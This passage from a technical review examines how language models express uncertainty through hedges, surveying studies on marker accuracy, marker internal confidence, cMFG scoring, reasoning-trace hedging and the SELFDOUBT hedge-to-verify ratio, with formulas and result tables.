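Fourteen of the questions were also faulty because they referred to a list of options that the models never saw, and more than 90% of the answers to these were wrong. Other questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common falsehoods. A model may have learned such a falsehood as fact, which would make it less likely to hedge.

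The set-up may also have reduced hedging. Sadi and colleagues turned reasoning off for the two Gemma models and put the other three on their lowest reasoning setting, so the results describe answers given with little or no reasoning. The instruction to be concise could have discouraged phrases like "I'm not certain, but". The researchers did not test proprietary models or languages other than English.

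Finally, the study can't show whether the hedges tracked the models' own uncertainty. The researchers had planned to ask questions repeatedly and compare the answers, but didn't run that test, and the service they used returned no token probabilities.

### Hedging when the prompt invites or requires it

Ulmer and colleagues asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, 250 trivia questions. They instructed the models to give their confidence as a percentage, use hedges or similar wording, or leave their confidence unstated. Hedging was therefore optional, but not fully unprompted, because the prompt mentioned it.

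They compared two groups of epistemic markers, weakeners such as "might" and strengtheners such as "definitely", using a statistic called Yule's Y. Let a be the number of wrong answers with a weakener, b the number of right answers with a weakener, c the number of wrong answers with a strengthener, and d the number of right answers with a strengthener. Then

Y = (√(ad) − √(bc)) / (√(ad) + √(bc))

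Y is 1 if weakeners appear only on wrong answers and strengtheners only on right ones, 0 if there is no association, and −1 if the pattern is reversed. Ulmer and colleagues found values ranging from perfect use to negative association, depending on the model and the conversational setting.

Y reaches 1 as soon as either b or c is zero, so a model that uses few markers can get a perfect score almost by accident. Y also leaves out plain statements, which make up most of the text in ordinary answers. Suppose a model gets 100 questions right and 100 wrong. It uses a weakener on 4 wrong answers and 1 right one, a strengthener on 1 wrong answer and 4 right ones, and no marker on the other 190. Y is 0.6, but AUROC is only 0.53. The counts from *Wrong with Confidence* give a Y of about 0.24 if all unhedged answers are counted as strengthened.

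The choice of markers also affects the result. Ulmer and colleagues used a list with "likely" and "I believe" among the strengtheners, although many readers would take "I believe it was 1931" as a sign of doubt.

Their more telling result came from asking the same trivia questions in different settings. In a neutral setting, most models expressed confidence in either words or numbers, or not at all. When the prompt cast them as a citizen answering a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words and numbers. Since the questions were the same, the extra hedging must have come from the role, much as people hedge more with their superiors.

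If rarity were the main weakness of hedges, requiring one in every answer should make them more useful. Terranova and colleagues came close to testing this. They asked five fairly small models (8 to 12 billion parameters) 500 questions in each of seven languages, without answer options, and told them to describe their confidence with a hedge. They converted each hedge into a number by comparing it with phrases that native speakers had rated.

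The AUROC was 0.564, almost the same as in *Wrong with Confidence*, even though the prompt called for a hedge every time and the scores could take many values instead of three. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and questions were different, but it suggests that more frequent hedging would not be enough to make hedges a good warning of error. The average probability of the answer's tokens did no better, with an AUROC of 0.554.

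The hedges were also badly calibrated. Terranova and colleagues measured this with expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between each group's confidence and its accuracy. The error was 0.490 for hedges and 0.537 for token probabilities, where 0 is perfect. Only about a quarter of the answers were right, so much of the error must come from overconfidence.

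English may be a favourable case. In a larger multiple-choice test, Terranova and colleagues averaged over several measures of confidence, including hedges, and found better calibration in English than in German, Italian, Hindi, Japanese or Chinese. Only French did not differ significantly from English. The models' answers were also more accurate in English, which explains only part of its lead. Italian and Hindi speakers read phrases of low certainty as more confident than most other groups did, and Japanese speakers read phrases of high certainty as less confident. A table of hedge values made for English would therefore be wrong for equivalent phrases in other languages.

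### Why hedges are rare and tied to topic

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in four datasets for instruction tuning, the stage of training in which a model learns from examples of requests and good responses. Three of the four contained more strengtheners than weakeners. But the list of strengtheners includes "must", "will", "cannot" and "fact", which don't always express confidence. In a recipe, for example, "the oven must be hot" is an instruction. In three of the datasets, the largest group of markers was the one classed as neutral or ambiguous. The counts are consistent with the idea that the training text contains few examples of doubt, but they don't show how training on that text affects models.

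The same researchers found that marker use varies by subject, both in human writing and in the models' answers. Markers that were common in news, scientific papers, books and online comments also tended to be common in the models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. Models may be reproducing the habits of each kind of writing, regardless of how difficult the question is. The correlations could also arise because words like "may" and "could" are common everywhere. Ulmer and colleagues didn't know whether the models had been trained on the texts in which they counted markers.

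More direct evidence of a preference for decisive answers comes from reward models, not from chatbots themselves. Reward models are programs that score answers according to what people are expected to prefer, and developers use the scores to train chatbots. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, gave five reward models pairs of answers that differed only in whether they said "The answer is X" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". Ideally, a reward model that can tell right from wrong would prefer the hedged version when X is wrong. In 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the plain wrong answer won more often than the hedged one.

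The penalty often outweighed correctness. When Fein and colleagues added the hedge to the right answer but not to the wrong one, the reward models chose the right answer less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. One of the five models, which led a standard leaderboard for reward models, chose a hedged right answer over a plain wrong one only 46% of the time on MMLU, a broad test of academic subjects. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for dropping its hedges, but Fein and colleagues tested only one, rather heavy hedge and didn't train a chatbot.

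If this were the whole explanation, models should hedge more before such training than after it. Ulmer and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhou and others in which models without the training had a weaker preference for strengtheners. But *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) reports that base models, which have had no instruction tuning, produced significantly fewer epistemic markers than tuned ones. Both findings can be right, because the second comes from an experiment on expressing confidence through markers, and base models are worse at following any instruction, including one to express confidence. Tuning could make models better at hedging on request but less likely to hedge unprompted.

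Another explanation is that benchmarks reward guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, note that most popular benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so even a wild guess has a higher expected score than declining. If wrong answers lost 3 points, guessing would have a higher expected score only when p was above 0.75, because p − 3(1 − p) is negative below that. Developers choose between models partly by their benchmark scores, so they may favour the ones that guess. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini but made far more errors, because GPT-5-mini often declined to answer.

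Sadi and colleagues interpret their results as what this account predicts. The fit is only partial, since a model optimized solely for accuracy scores would not have asked for clarification a third of the time. More importantly, Kalai and colleagues' argument is about whether a model answers, while hedging is about how it words the answer. A grader that checks only the facts will give "I think it was 1931" and "It was 1931" the same mark. Such grading gives developers no reason to encourage hedges, but it doesn't penalize them either, so it explains confident guessing better than it explains the lack of hedges. The reward models' tendency to score hedged answers lower explains that lack more directly.

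Models may also be bad at choosing words for probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) gave nine models simulated predictions about events such as floods and had them pick a phrase for each, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". The models usually picked the same phrase when given the same prediction again, but their phrases didn't reliably follow the order of the numbers. They did worse when describing how certain a prediction was than when describing how likely the event was. Giving them the relevant summary figures, so that they had nothing to calculate, didn't fix the problem. The predictions came from outside the model, so the experiment doesn't show how well models put their own uncertainty into words. Testing that would require a separate measure of their uncertainty to compare with the words.

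## Experiments on what a particular hedge means for a model

The studies of ordinary answers mostly treated hedges as one group, which could hide useful differences between them. Suppose a model's answers with "probably" were right 80% of the time and its answers with "might" were right 40% of the time. Anyone who knew those numbers could use the model's hedges to estimate well how likely an answer was to be right, even if people use the words quite differently. But the numbers would have to stay about the same across different kinds of questions.

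An early experiment gave reason to doubt that markers have such fixed meanings. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) added one of 50 expressions, such as "I think it's" or "I'm certain it's", to the end of trivia questions and had models finish the sentence. GPT-3's accuracy averaged 47% after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty. On questions about capital cities, it was only 14% after "We realize it's" but 100% after many other expressions. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap in the same direction, with 82% after hedges and 79% after expressions like "undoubtedly".

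Zhou and colleagues suggest that the models were imitating patterns in their training text. In one popular training dataset, expressions of uncertainty tended to appear in answers on question-and-answer websites, and expressions of certainty in questions. A model that continues "I'm certain it's" may therefore be imitating text in which people ask for facts rather than supply them. The experiment shows how a supplied marker changes the answer, but it doesn't show what a marker means when the model chooses it.

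### How often answers with a given marker are right

*Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* examines markers that models chose themselves, after a prompt that asked them to express their confidence in words. For a marker W, a set of questions D and a model M, the researchers calculated

accuracy(W, D, M) = (right answers containing W) / (all answers containing W)

They call this value "marker confidence", but "marker accuracy" is clearer, because it involves no measure of the model's own uncertainty. They calculated it for seven models, including GPT-4o, on seven sets of questions in subjects such as medicine, law and school mathematics. They then checked how well the values predicted accuracy on other questions.

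The markers' average calibration error was 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same set and 17.7 points on questions from a different set. The error was 16.6 points when the models gave percentages instead. This comparison favours the markers, because the researchers had estimated the markers' values from questions with known answers but took the percentages as the models gave them. The markers still did worse than the percentages on unfamiliar sets for six of the seven models.

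The good result within a set is also weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a model gets 70% of a set right and adds "probably" to its answers at random. About 70% of its answers with "probably" will be right, both in the questions used to estimate the value and in the new ones. On a harder set, the value will fall along with the model's overall accuracy. Real markers behaved somewhat like this. A marker's accuracy on a set had an average correlation of 0.76 with the model's overall accuracy on that set. The order of the markers also changed between sets, with an average rank correlation of 0.21, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

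Small samples don't explain the unstable order. The main analysis included markers that appeared as few as 10 times, and 7 right answers out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 40% to 89%. But when the researchers kept only markers that appeared at least 100 times, the rank correlation was still 0.21. The standard deviation across markers within a set did fall, from 20% of the average to 12%, so some of the differences between markers were probably noise.

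An alternative is to use the values people attach to the words. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, built a table of 115 markers from psychological studies, with an average of 336 human ratings each. They gave GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 a list of markers and some worked examples, then scored each answer by averaging the values people gave its markers. The scores separated right from wrong answers better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics, where answers that sounded less certain were more often right.

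Duan and colleagues then replaced the human values with values fitted to each model. Their method, VOCAL, chooses the values that best predict which answers are right. If n answers contain only a certain marker and k of them are right, the method gives the marker a value c that minimizes

−k log c − (n − k) log(1 − c)

The minimum is at c = k/n, which is the marker's accuracy. The full method also averages the values when an answer contains several markers, and gives markers with similar meanings similar values, which helps with rare markers. The fitted scores did better than other methods that use a single answer, and about as well as methods that compare several answers. But marker accuracy changes so much between sets of questions that a user would probably need to refit the values for each new kind of question.

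### How confident a model is when it uses a marker

Marker accuracy could vary even if a marker reported the model's uncertainty perfectly. A model that had learned many falsehoods about one subject would be confidently wrong there more often, so its most confident wording would go with lower accuracy. Liu and Cohan avoided this problem by replacing accuracy with intrinsic confidence. Their measure, marker internal confidence (MIC), is

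MIC(E, M, D) = the average intrinsic confidence of the sentences containing marker E in model M's answers to question set D

They estimated confidence in each sentence by sampling 20 more answers. A sample that contradicted the sentence counted fully against it, and one that neither supported nor contradicted it counted half as much.

MIC doesn't depend on what people take a word to mean, so it tests only whether a model uses each word consistently. If a model wrote "perhaps" whenever its confidence was about 0.9, readers would underestimate its confidence, but the MIC of "perhaps" would be 0.9 everywhere, and a program could recover the model's confidence from the word. Earlier tests of faithfulness would have counted this use of the word as a failure.

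Liu and Cohan tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. They used the MIC from one group of questions to predict the model's confidence in individual sentences from another. Depending on the model, the average error ranged from 0.08 to 0.16 when both groups came from the same task, and from 0.12 to 0.29 when they came from different tasks. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

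Some of the values for Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, show how far a marker can move:

| Marker | SimpleQA (hard factual questions) | PopQA (facts about often obscure subjects) | WNLI (sentence pairs) | SciQ (science exam questions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| might | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.86 |

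The model's confidence was much higher when it used "possibly" on science exam questions than when it used "probably" on SimpleQA. Someone who saw only the word, without knowing how hard the questions were, could learn little about the model's confidence.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the lowest error across tasks, 0.12, but its markers barely differed from one another. Within a task, the standard deviation of their MICs was only 8% of the average. If every marker goes with nearly the same confidence, the values transfer easily between tasks but carry little information, so a low error doesn't necessarily mean that a model uses its markers well.

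The order of the markers appears much more stable than their values, partly because Liu and Cohan included "no hedge" in the ranking as if it were a marker. Removing it lowered the average rank correlation between tasks from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation also fell for ten of the other 12 models, including a drop from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. A single entry can have this much influence because the lists are short. If "no hedge" always comes first in a list of five and the other four entries are in random order, the average rank correlation between two such lists is 0.5, even though the four hedges have no stable order.

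So for most of these models, the difference between hedging and not hedging is more stable than the differences among hedges. There are exceptions, such as GPT-5 on SciQ, where plain statements had an average confidence of 0.74 and sentences with "most likely" had 0.81. This may be because the plain statements included extra details that the other samples didn't mention, each of which would count half against the sentence.

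### Whether the prompt caused the problem

Liu and Cohan's prompt told the models to hedge and allowed at most one hedge per sentence, so the results may not apply to hedges that models produce unprompted. When they removed the one-hedge limit for three models, the average stayed between about 1.0 and 1.4 hedges per sentence. The limit therefore changed little for most sentences, although an average of 1.4 implies that a fair number contained more than one hedge.

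This check did not address a more serious problem, which is that the prompt instructed the model to hedge. Liu and Cohan describe the prompt as an instruction to use a marker when the model is uncertain, but the prompt's actual instruction is to give "your hedged answer", with no exception for when the model is certain. Qwen3-32B answered one question with "It is likely that the gas used in carbonated beverages is carbon dioxide", and all its other samples agreed. It may have hedged only because of the instruction. On easy questions, such hedges would push the MIC of every marker towards 1, which would produce much of the variation between easy and hard tasks. An experiment on spontaneous hedges would avoid this problem, but it would need far more answers to collect enough examples of each marker.

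The models also answered with reasoning turned off or at its lowest setting. Their use of hedges after long reasoning could be different.

### How models interpret probability words

A model might use hedges inconsistently because the words have no stable meaning for it. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) tested this by asking 19 models to assign a probability to each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the answers with averages from 20 older studies of people.

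On average, the models ranked the words in the same order as people did, but gave most of them somewhat higher probabilities. The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51% for models and 37% for people. People's answers for this word fall into two groups, one near zero and the other near 50%. Duan and colleagues found a difference in the same direction when models used "possible" in answers, where the models' uncertainty was lower than the human ratings implied.

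Petridis and colleagues also tested whether each model's interpretation was consistent. They gave a model a number from 0 to 100, asked for a word to describe it, and then, in a separate query, asked what number the word represents. The final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points for GPT-5.5, 4.6 for GPT-5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four small models had average errors of more than 25 points, which is the average error from answering 50 every time. For one of them, Mistral-7B, the final numbers had no detectable relationship to the original ones.

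A lack of vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the main problem for large models. GPT-5, which was tested in both experiments, could turn a number into a word and back with an error of about 5 points, but the confidence behind its markers varied by about 26 points from one task to another. It seems to have more trouble choosing a word that matches its own confidence, which it isn't given as a number. The comparison is only suggestive, because the two errors measure different things and the words in the second experiment appeared without context.

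Petridis and colleagues warn that a patient who reads "side effects are unlikely" may infer a lower risk than the model's interpretation of "unlikely" implies. That would follow if models use "unlikely" for the same probability they report when asked about the word, but the experiment didn't test whether they do.

### Scoring faithful calibration

MIC measures whether a model is consistent, but readers also need its wording to sound as confident as the model is. Faithful calibration measures how closely the decisiveness of the wording, which a judge model usually rates, matches the model's intrinsic confidence. A simple average of faithfulness over all answers can be misleading. Suppose a model states 100 answers with complete certainty, and its intrinsic confidence is 1 for 90 of them and 0.2 for the other 10. The average faithfulness is 0.92, even though the model signalled no doubt about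 those 10 answers.

The usual score, conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), gives equal weight to each level of confidence instead of each answer. It leaves out refusals, divides the other answers into ten groups by intrinsic confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on), averages faithfulness within each group, and then averages the groups. In the example, only two groups contain answers, and their average is 0.6.

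Yona and colleagues explain that a cMFG of 0.5 means that a model's wording is independent of its confidence. They report that leading models typically score 0.5 to 0.7, and conclude that the models' wording reflects their confidence only weakly. The 0.5 baseline is correct for a model that always sounds certain, because its decisiveness is always 1 and its faithfulness therefore equals its intrinsic confidence, which averages 0.5 across the ten groups.

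But the baseline is higher for a model that hedges. If a model gives every answer a constant decisiveness d, its expected score is

cMFG = 1 − [d² + (1 − d)²] / 2

This is 0.5 when d is 1, but 0.71 when d is 0.7 and 0.75 when d is 0.5. A model that attached the same moderate hedge to everything could therefore score above the range for leading models without tracking its confidence. An improvement in cMFG means little unless the researchers also show that the hedges vary with confidence.

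Empty groups can also distort the score. If a model's confidence is always above 0.8, eight of the ten groups are empty. Filling them with 0.5 caps the model's score at 0.6, even if its wording matches its confidence perfectly. Gani and colleagues use a revised score, cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that the model shows, so cMFG\* and cMFG values aren't directly comparable.

### Reasoning models

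Gani and colleagues applied cMFG\* to models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They estimated intrinsic confidence in three ways: from token probabilities, from token probabilities combined with the model's internal activations, and by repeated sampling. For repeated sampling, they gave the model its own reasoning up to a given step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original step.

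Their two main models, QwQ-32B and a small version of DeepSeek-R1, scored between 0.65 and 0.79 on five sets of difficult questions. The result depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with repeated sampling. Hedges therefore appear to track the model's uncertainty fairly well by the first estimate but barely at all by the second. Gani and colleagues conclude that no single estimate is enough.

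They also compared ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. On graduate-level questions, the training reduced the average decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence according to token probabilities rose slightly, from 0.74 to 0.79. Its cMFG\* fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The trained model wrote more hesitations and corrections without becoming less confident, perhaps because it had copied DeepSeek-R1's style. However, Gani and colleagues don't report repeated sampling for this comparison. The token-probability estimate also averages the negative logarithms of probabilities, which have no upper limit, so the researchers had to choose how to convert it to a scale from 0 to 1. The size of the gap between confidence and wording depends partly on that choice.

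Prompting didn't help much. Telling reasoning models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence left cMFG\* almost unchanged on average, although earlier work had found that such prompts help non-reasoning models. When Liu and Cohan tried a similar prompt on four non-reasoning models, the differences between their markers shrank.

### The case for faithful hedging

A perfectly faithful model would still state some falsehoods with complete confidence. Yona and colleagues argue that faithful hedging is still useful because it lets a model share uncertain information without presenting it as fact. They compare such a model to a doctor who doesn't know everything but whom patients trust for distinguishing a firm diagnosis from a hypothesis.

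Suppose a model answers 100 questions. Its intrinsic confidence is close to 1 for 60 of the answers, of which 6 are wrong, and 0.6 for the other 40, of which 16 are wrong. The model can treat the uncertain answers in three ways:

| | Wrong and unhedged | Wrong but hedged | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| State everything plainly | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| Withhold uncertain answers | 6 | 0 | 24 |
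| Hedge uncertain answers | 6 | 16 | 0 |

Hedging keeps the 24 right answers that withholding would lose, and leaves only 6 errors without a warning. As a yes/no sign of error, these hedges would have an AUROC of 0.71, compared with about 0.57 for the unprompted hedges in *Wrong with Confidence*. The benefit depends on the uncertain answers being wrong more often than the confident ones. If they weren't, readers could still learn from a faithful hedge that the model might answer differently next time, but they couldn't use it to find errors.

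One objection to hedging is that people prefer decisive answers and may mistake hedging for incompetence. Yona and colleagues reply that a model can hedge a single date or line of code without weakening the rest of its answer. They tell critics who would rather make models more knowledgeable that this aim is compatible with hedging.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to hedge faithfully, with some success. But a model could learn to imitate faithful hedging, for instance by hedging whenever a question mentions someone obscure. This might improve its score, since models tend to be less certain about obscure people, but the model would also hedge on obscure facts it can recall reliably.

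## Studies of hedging in reasoning traces

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can often read it in full or in a summary from the provider. A hedge in this text doesn't mean the same as a hedge in an answer, because it may concern an idea that the model later drops. In *Read Your Own Mind*, for example, Podolak and Verma (2025) asked a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 where the Fitzwilliam Museum is. Its trace began with "not exactly sure", went through London and Oxford with a "maybe" and an "I think", and ended with the correct answer, Cambridge, at a stated confidence of 95%. Counting the hedges in this trace would overstate the doubt that remained at the end.

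### Hedging rates and accuracy

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) was an early test of whether such doubt correlates with errors. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 4,428 mathematics problems from the Omni-MATH collection and 2,088 open-ended questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. They calculated each trace's hedging rate, here the share of its sentences with at least one expression from a fixed list.

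The list includes "might", "could", "seems", "perhaps", "probably", "usually" and "to some extent". It also includes "would", "should" and "quite", which often express no doubt in mathematics ("the area would then be 12"). It leaves out "maybe", "I think" and "not sure". These omissions matter because models often express doubt in traces with phrases like "I'm not sure" or "I'm confused", according to *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026).

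The median hedging rate was about 10% on Omni-MATH and 20% on Humanity's Last Exam, so the models hedged more on the harder set. Within each set, traces with more hedges were less often right, but the relationship was weak:

| Model and questions | Accuracy | Correlation of hedging rate with accuracy | Variance explained | Approximate AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | 72.5% | −0.24 | 5.8% | 0.65 |
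| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | 69.1% | −0.14 | 2.0% | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Humanity's Last Exam | 8.6% | −0.10 | 1.0% | 0.60 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Humanity's Last Exam | 9.2% | −0.04 | 0.2% | 0.54 |

Squaring the correlations shows that differences in hedging account for less than 6% of the variation in whether answers were right, even where the correlation is strongest. The last correlation is not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

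The last column is a rough conversion that assumes hedging rates follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers. All four values are low, though they look slightly better than the correlations because a correlation with a yes/no outcome shrinks when one outcome is rare. DeepSeek-R1 got so few questions right on Humanity's Last Exam that its correlation of −0.10 implies about the same AUROC as Claude's −0.14 on Omni-MATH.

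The two weakest correlations come from models that scored only around 9% on Humanity's Last Exam. Newer models score much higher; the AI software company Vellum lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them. Their accuracy is closer to what the older models achieved on Omni-MATH, where hedging was somewhat more informative, but their hedging habits may also be different.

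Question difficulty alone could produce these correlations, since hard questions tend to cause both more hedging and more errors. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) compared right and wrong answers to the same questions, controlling for trace length. It found clearly more hedging in the wrong answers on one of two task types.

### Words that accompany wrong answers

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues got stronger results from individual words. For every word that appeared in at least 300 traces from each model on each benchmark, they calculated a relative accuracy by dividing the accuracy of the traces containing the word by the overall accuracy. A relative accuracy of 0.5 means traces with the word were right half as often as average.

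| Word | DeepSeek-R1, Omni-MATH | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Omni-MATH | Average over all four combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| guess | 0.42 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| stuck | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| probably | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| could | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.91 |

When DeepSeek-R1 used "guess" on a mathematics problem, it was right only about 30% of the time, compared with 72.5% overall. The list of hedges included "could" but not "guess" or "stuck", which probably explains some of why the hedging rate was a weak signal of error. A model may write "could" to introduce one of many ideas, but when it writes "guess", it has often failed to derive an answer. The estimates for Humanity's Last Exam are much less certain. DeepSeek-R1's value for "guess" was 0.69 ± 0.29.

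These figures don't show that the words themselves express doubt. The 25 words most consistently linked to errors include "positions", "combination" and "constraints", which are common in counting problems. DeepSeek-R1 got 58% of the discrete mathematics problems right, against 78% in algebra, so these words may just be more common in a harder topic. Long traces also contain more distinct words and, on Omni-MATH, were more often wrong. That may be why even "an" had an average relative accuracy of 0.96, and why only one word, "so", was linked to higher accuracy in all four combinations, probably by chance.

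Ahtisham and colleagues found a similar pattern in short explanations of classroom labels. The explanations used "believe" and "think" more often when the label was wrong, and "therefore" and "because" more often when it was right. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also found "therefore" among the words with the highest relative accuracy, but attributed this to the models' better results on mathematical questions.

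They turned their findings into a rule that marks an answer as wrong if its trace contains any of the five worst words. On Omni-MATH, the rule flagged 61% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, it flagged 66% of wrong answers and 44% of right ones. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, but in practice the benefit depends on how often the model is right. If a model got 70% of mathematics problems right, keeping only the unflagged answers would raise its accuracy to about 81%. If it got 9% of the questions right on Humanity's Last Exam, only 14% of the unflagged answers would be right.

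The rule easily beat the models' stated confidence, but the comparison was unfair. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues accepted each answer at random, with a probability equal to the model's stated confidence, rather than looking for the best cut-off. Because the models nearly always stated high confidence, this procedure rejected just 1 of 140 answers on Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers also appear to have picked the five words using all the answers, including those in the test sets, which would make the rule look better than it would on new questions.

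### The hedge-to-verify ratio

In the museum example, the model raised an alternative and then rejected it. Pandey, Raghu and Pandey (2026) tried to account for this in *SELFDOUBT* by counting signs of checking as well as hedges. They also replaced the fixed word list with one for each model.

The researchers first asked four language models, five times each, for 50 words that people use when they are uncertain and 50 that people use when testing an answer. They kept a word if at least three of the four models included it in at least three of their five lists. They then used an embedding model, which represents the meaning of a phrase as a list of numbers, to find the ten words closest to the centre of each group. The hedges included "possibly", "maybe" and "seems", and the checking words included "check", "recheck" and "prove".

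To build a list for a particular model, they took 90 of its traces, without needing to know which answers were right. They extracted every phrase of one to three words that appeared in at least nine of the traces and calculated

Δ(phrase) = similarity to the checking words − similarity to the hedges

The method counts a phrase as a check if its Δ is high enough, counts it as a hedge if its Δ is low enough, and otherwise ignores it. Suppose "not sure" has a similarity of 0.45 to the checking words and 0.70 to the hedges. Its Δ is −0.25, which is below the cut-off of −0.20 for the small model Qwen3 4B, so it counts as a hedge for that model.

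The hedge-to-verify ratio of a trace is HVR = h / (v + 1), where h is the number of hedging phrases and v the number of checking phrases, such as "let me check". In a trace with 6 hedging phrases, going from 2 checking phrases to 5 lowers the ratio from 2 to 1. The idea is that a model that checks its doubts has probably resolved some of them. But a checking phrase lowers the ratio even if no check follows or the check finds a mistake.

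The full SELFDOUBT score adds the model's stated confidence, V, after converting both measurements to z-scores:

s = z(−HVR) + z(V)

Suppose a model's HVR has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.8, and its stated confidence has an average of 90% and a standard deviation of 8 points. For an answer with an HVR of 2 and a stated confidence of 94%, the HVR part is −1.25 and the confidence part is 0.5, so s is −0.75. If the trace had 5 checks instead of 2, its HVR would be 1 and s would be 0.5.

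Pandey and colleagues use the score in a two-stage rule. The first stage accepts any answer whose trace contains no hedges, regardless of stated confidence. The second accepts a hedged answer if s is at least 0, and sets the rest aside for a person or a better model. In the example, the rule would accept the answer because of the three extra checks. Users who want fewer errors can raise the cut-off.

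The method requires some human judgement, although Pandey and colleagues write that it involves no manual curation. They set the cut-offs for each model after looking at how the candidate phrases were distributed. They also chose to start from ten words because that gave the best AUROC in their tests, although the differences were small. The cut-offs had a larger effect. When the researchers multiplied them by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, AUROC varied by 2.5 points for the full score and by 12.6 points for HVR alone.

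Each model may not always need its own list. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) used GPT-5 to extract expressions of doubt from 9,600 mathematics traces and found very similar wording in Qwen3, QwQ and DeepSeek models, although the DeepSeek models tested were built on Qwen. In *SELFDOUBT*, the full score did about as well with only the starting words as with the model-specific lists. For HVR alone, the model-specific lists helped with summaries. On one set of questions, they raised its AUROC for Claude from 0.70 to 0.83.

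### How well the scores rank answers

Pandey and colleagues tested seven models on three sets of questions, for a total of 21 runs. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science), MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles). Four of the models, from the Qwen3 and GPT OSS families, provided full traces, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash provided only summaries. The table gives the average AUROC for several scores.

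| Score | Full traces (12 runs) | Summaries (9 runs) | All 21 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HVR and stated confidence (SELFDOUBT) | 0.798 | 0.778 | 0.790 |
| Trace length and stated confidence | 0.766 | 0.788 | 0.775 |
| HVR | 0.767 | 0.729 | 0.751 |
| Stated confidence | 0.748 | 0.742 | 0.745 |
| Semantic entropy (10 samples) | 0.757 | 0.720 | 0.741 |
| Trace length | 0.674 | 0.726 | 0.696 |

HVR did much better than hedges in ordinary answers, which had an AUROC of about 0.57 in *Wrong with Confidence*. It also did better than the approximate values for the hedging rates of DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The questions and models differed, so the improvement could have several causes. Without a comparison with the same hedges counted alone, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from counting checks.

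Adding HVR to stated confidence raised AUROC from 0.745 to 0.790, so the trace contains information that the stated number doesn't. But trace length added nearly as much. SELFDOUBT beat the combination of length and stated confidence in only 12 of the 21 runs, and the average difference of 0.014 was not significant (p = 0.15). Its lead was significant on full traces (p = 0.026), but it lost in six of the nine runs with summaries. For commercial models that show only summaries, counting hedges may therefore offer no advantage over measuring length.

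Semantic entropy measures how widely the meanings of repeated answers vary. SELFDOUBT had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 17 of the 21 runs and used about a tenth of the computation, since semantic entropy needed ten samples. The reported p-value of 0.001 is probably too low, because the test treats the runs as independent although they share models and questions. Both methods scored 0.899 on the average accuracy of accepted answers over all levels of coverage, a measure closer to how people would use them.

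The method worked poorly on Gemini, where HVR's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.71. Only 7 of Gemini's 775 summaries contained no hedge, and four of those seven answers were right. Pandey and colleagues attribute the poor result to the brevity of the summaries, which contained few usable phrases. Another possible cause is the cut-off for hedges, which was the loosest used for any model. A phrase counted as a hedge for Gemini if its Δ was below −0.05, so the list may have included phrases that express hardly any doubt.

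### Traces without hedges

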